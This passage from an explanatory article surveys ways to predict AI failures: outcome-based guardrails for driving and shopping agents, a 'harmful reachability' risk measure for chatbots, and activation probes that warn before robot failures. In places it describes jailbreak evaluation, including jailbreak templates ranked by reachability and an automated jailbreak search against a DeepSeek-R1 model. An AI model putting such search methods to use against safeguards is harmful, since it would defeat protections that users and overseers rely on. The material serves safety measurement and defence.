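In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) trained a guardrail for such agents. They defined failure by what happens in the world, such as a collision, instead of by what the agent writes. The guardrail, a one-billion-parameter Llama model, estimates the value of a proposed action from a text description of the situation. If the estimate is too low, it substitutes a safer action.

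In simulated driving, the margin was the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. When the guardrail drove the car by itself, it reached the goal in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A version given the car's exact state reached the goal in 85.2% of runs. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the best general-purpose model in the comparison, reached the goal in 39.5% of runs without special training, though newer models may do better.

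The guardrail mostly erred by rating actions as recoverable when they were not. It correctly rated 99% of the actions that still allowed recovery, but only 56% of those that did not.

Pandya and colleagues also trained a monitor to predict only whether the next action would cause an immediate failure. Even with a strong recovery policy to take over after each alarm, this monitor did not substantially improve the success rate because, as in the cliff example, its alarms often came when no action could prevent the crash.

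In the shopping test, an agent could remove at most five items to bring a cart under a $50 budget. The margin was the budget minus the cart's total. Two $80 carts have the same margin, but one with a $35 item comes under budget when that item is removed, while one with twenty $4 items is still over budget after five removals. The guardrail and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of eight carts, and the guardrail's base model succeeded with five. Eight carts are too few to rank the three models.

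This approach requires a simulator that reports failures reliably. A simulator can easily compute collisions and cart totals, but it can't easily compute whether a piece of advice eventually harms someone.

### Harmful reachability

The more useful question about a chatbot is how its answer is likely to end if it keeps choosing tokens in its usual way. We can write the risk after a text *x* as

*R*(*x*) = Σ *p*(*a* | *x*) *R*(*xa*),

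where *a* is a possible next token and *xa* is the text with that token added. *R* is 1 for a finished harmful answer and 0 for a finished harmless one. The formula resembles the one for *V*, but it averages over the possible next steps instead of taking the best.

Suppose a model opens its answer with "I" 95% of the time and with "Here" 5% of the time. The answer turns harmful in 1% of cases after "I" and in 90% after "Here". The overall risk is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.90, or about 5.5%. Greedy decoding would always open with "I" and would probably give a refusal. But if the model samples "Here", the risk rises from about 5.5% to 90% in one token.

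In October 2026, Kapoor and colleagues proposed a measure of this kind called harmful reachability, which is the total probability of all continuations of a given length that a judge counts as harmful. It separated Mistral-7B from the Qwen models, although all of them refused every plain request. Llama-3.1-8B scored lowest of the four models, at 0.002. The estimate leaves out unlikely tokens, so if the judge is right, the true probability for that length is at least as high as the estimate.

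Small probabilities matter when people can try again. If a prompt has a 0.1% chance of drawing a harmful answer each time, the chance of at least one in 1,000 independent samples is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%. If 0.1% is instead an average over many prompts, the chance for a randomly chosen prompt can be much lower. For example, if one prompt in 1,000 always draws a harmful answer and the others never do, the chance stays at 0.1% however many times that prompt is sampled.

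Kapoor and colleagues tested whether reachability predicts actual harmful answers. They combined 30 harmful requests with 18 jailbreak templates and sampled 100 answers to each of the 540 prompts. A different judge model classified the answers. The rank correlation between reachability and the share of harmful answers ranged from 0.53 to 0.73 across models. Harmful answers were 2.6 to 7.4 times as common when they chose the template with the highest reachability for each request as when they chose templates at random.

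The measure was less reliable for picking a single best attack. When it guided an automated search for jailbreaks against a small DeepSeek-R1 model, 73% of the searches found at least one successful jailbreak. But when it was also used to select the final prompt, that prompt worked in only 32% of the searches.

Unlike geometric measures, harmful reachability doesn't change when we stretch the axes of representation space, and it doesn't require failures to occupy a region of that space. But even with only two tokens per step, eight steps can produce 256 continuations for a judge to classify, whereas computing a distance requires only the activation from a single run.

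A geometric measure could estimate an outcome-based one with less computation. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) found that a linear readout of the activation explained 69% of the variance in how often altered versions of a prompt drew unsafe outputs, on held-out examples. But when human reviewers checked outputs from one model that the main judge had flagged, they considered only 14% harmful, so the readout may have predicted the judge's labels better than it predicted harm.

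### Warnings before a robot fails

Robot policies allow a more direct test of whether activations change before a failure, because a simulator records when each failure happens. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) studied OpenVLA, a seven-billion-parameter model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot actions. Covering part of the image with a black rectangle lowered the model's success rate from 57% to 17%.

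Researchers trained a probe to recognise the steps shortly before a failure. Within failed runs, it distinguished the last 15 steps before the failure from other steps with an AUROC of 0.97. Projecting activations onto the difference between the average activations of failed and successful runs gave an AUROC of only 0.65. The simpler measure again did not capture most of the information that a fitted probe used.

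When the researchers shifted the camera image instead of covering part of it with a black rectangle, the same probe's AUROC fell to 0.69, so some of the original signal was probably specific to the rectangle. The probe may also have learned how far a run had progressed, since many steps just before a failure come late in a run.

Even the 0.97 does not test whether the probe can predict failure on new runs, because the training and test runs used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed. Mahato and Ren call the result retrospective separability. The warning threshold was set on runs without visual disturbance, yet the probe still raised an average of 3.32 warnings per run on those same runs. Some of the warnings may have been justified, because the robot also failed in 43% of undisturbed runs, but an operator who stopped the robot at every warning would interrupt it several times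 per run.
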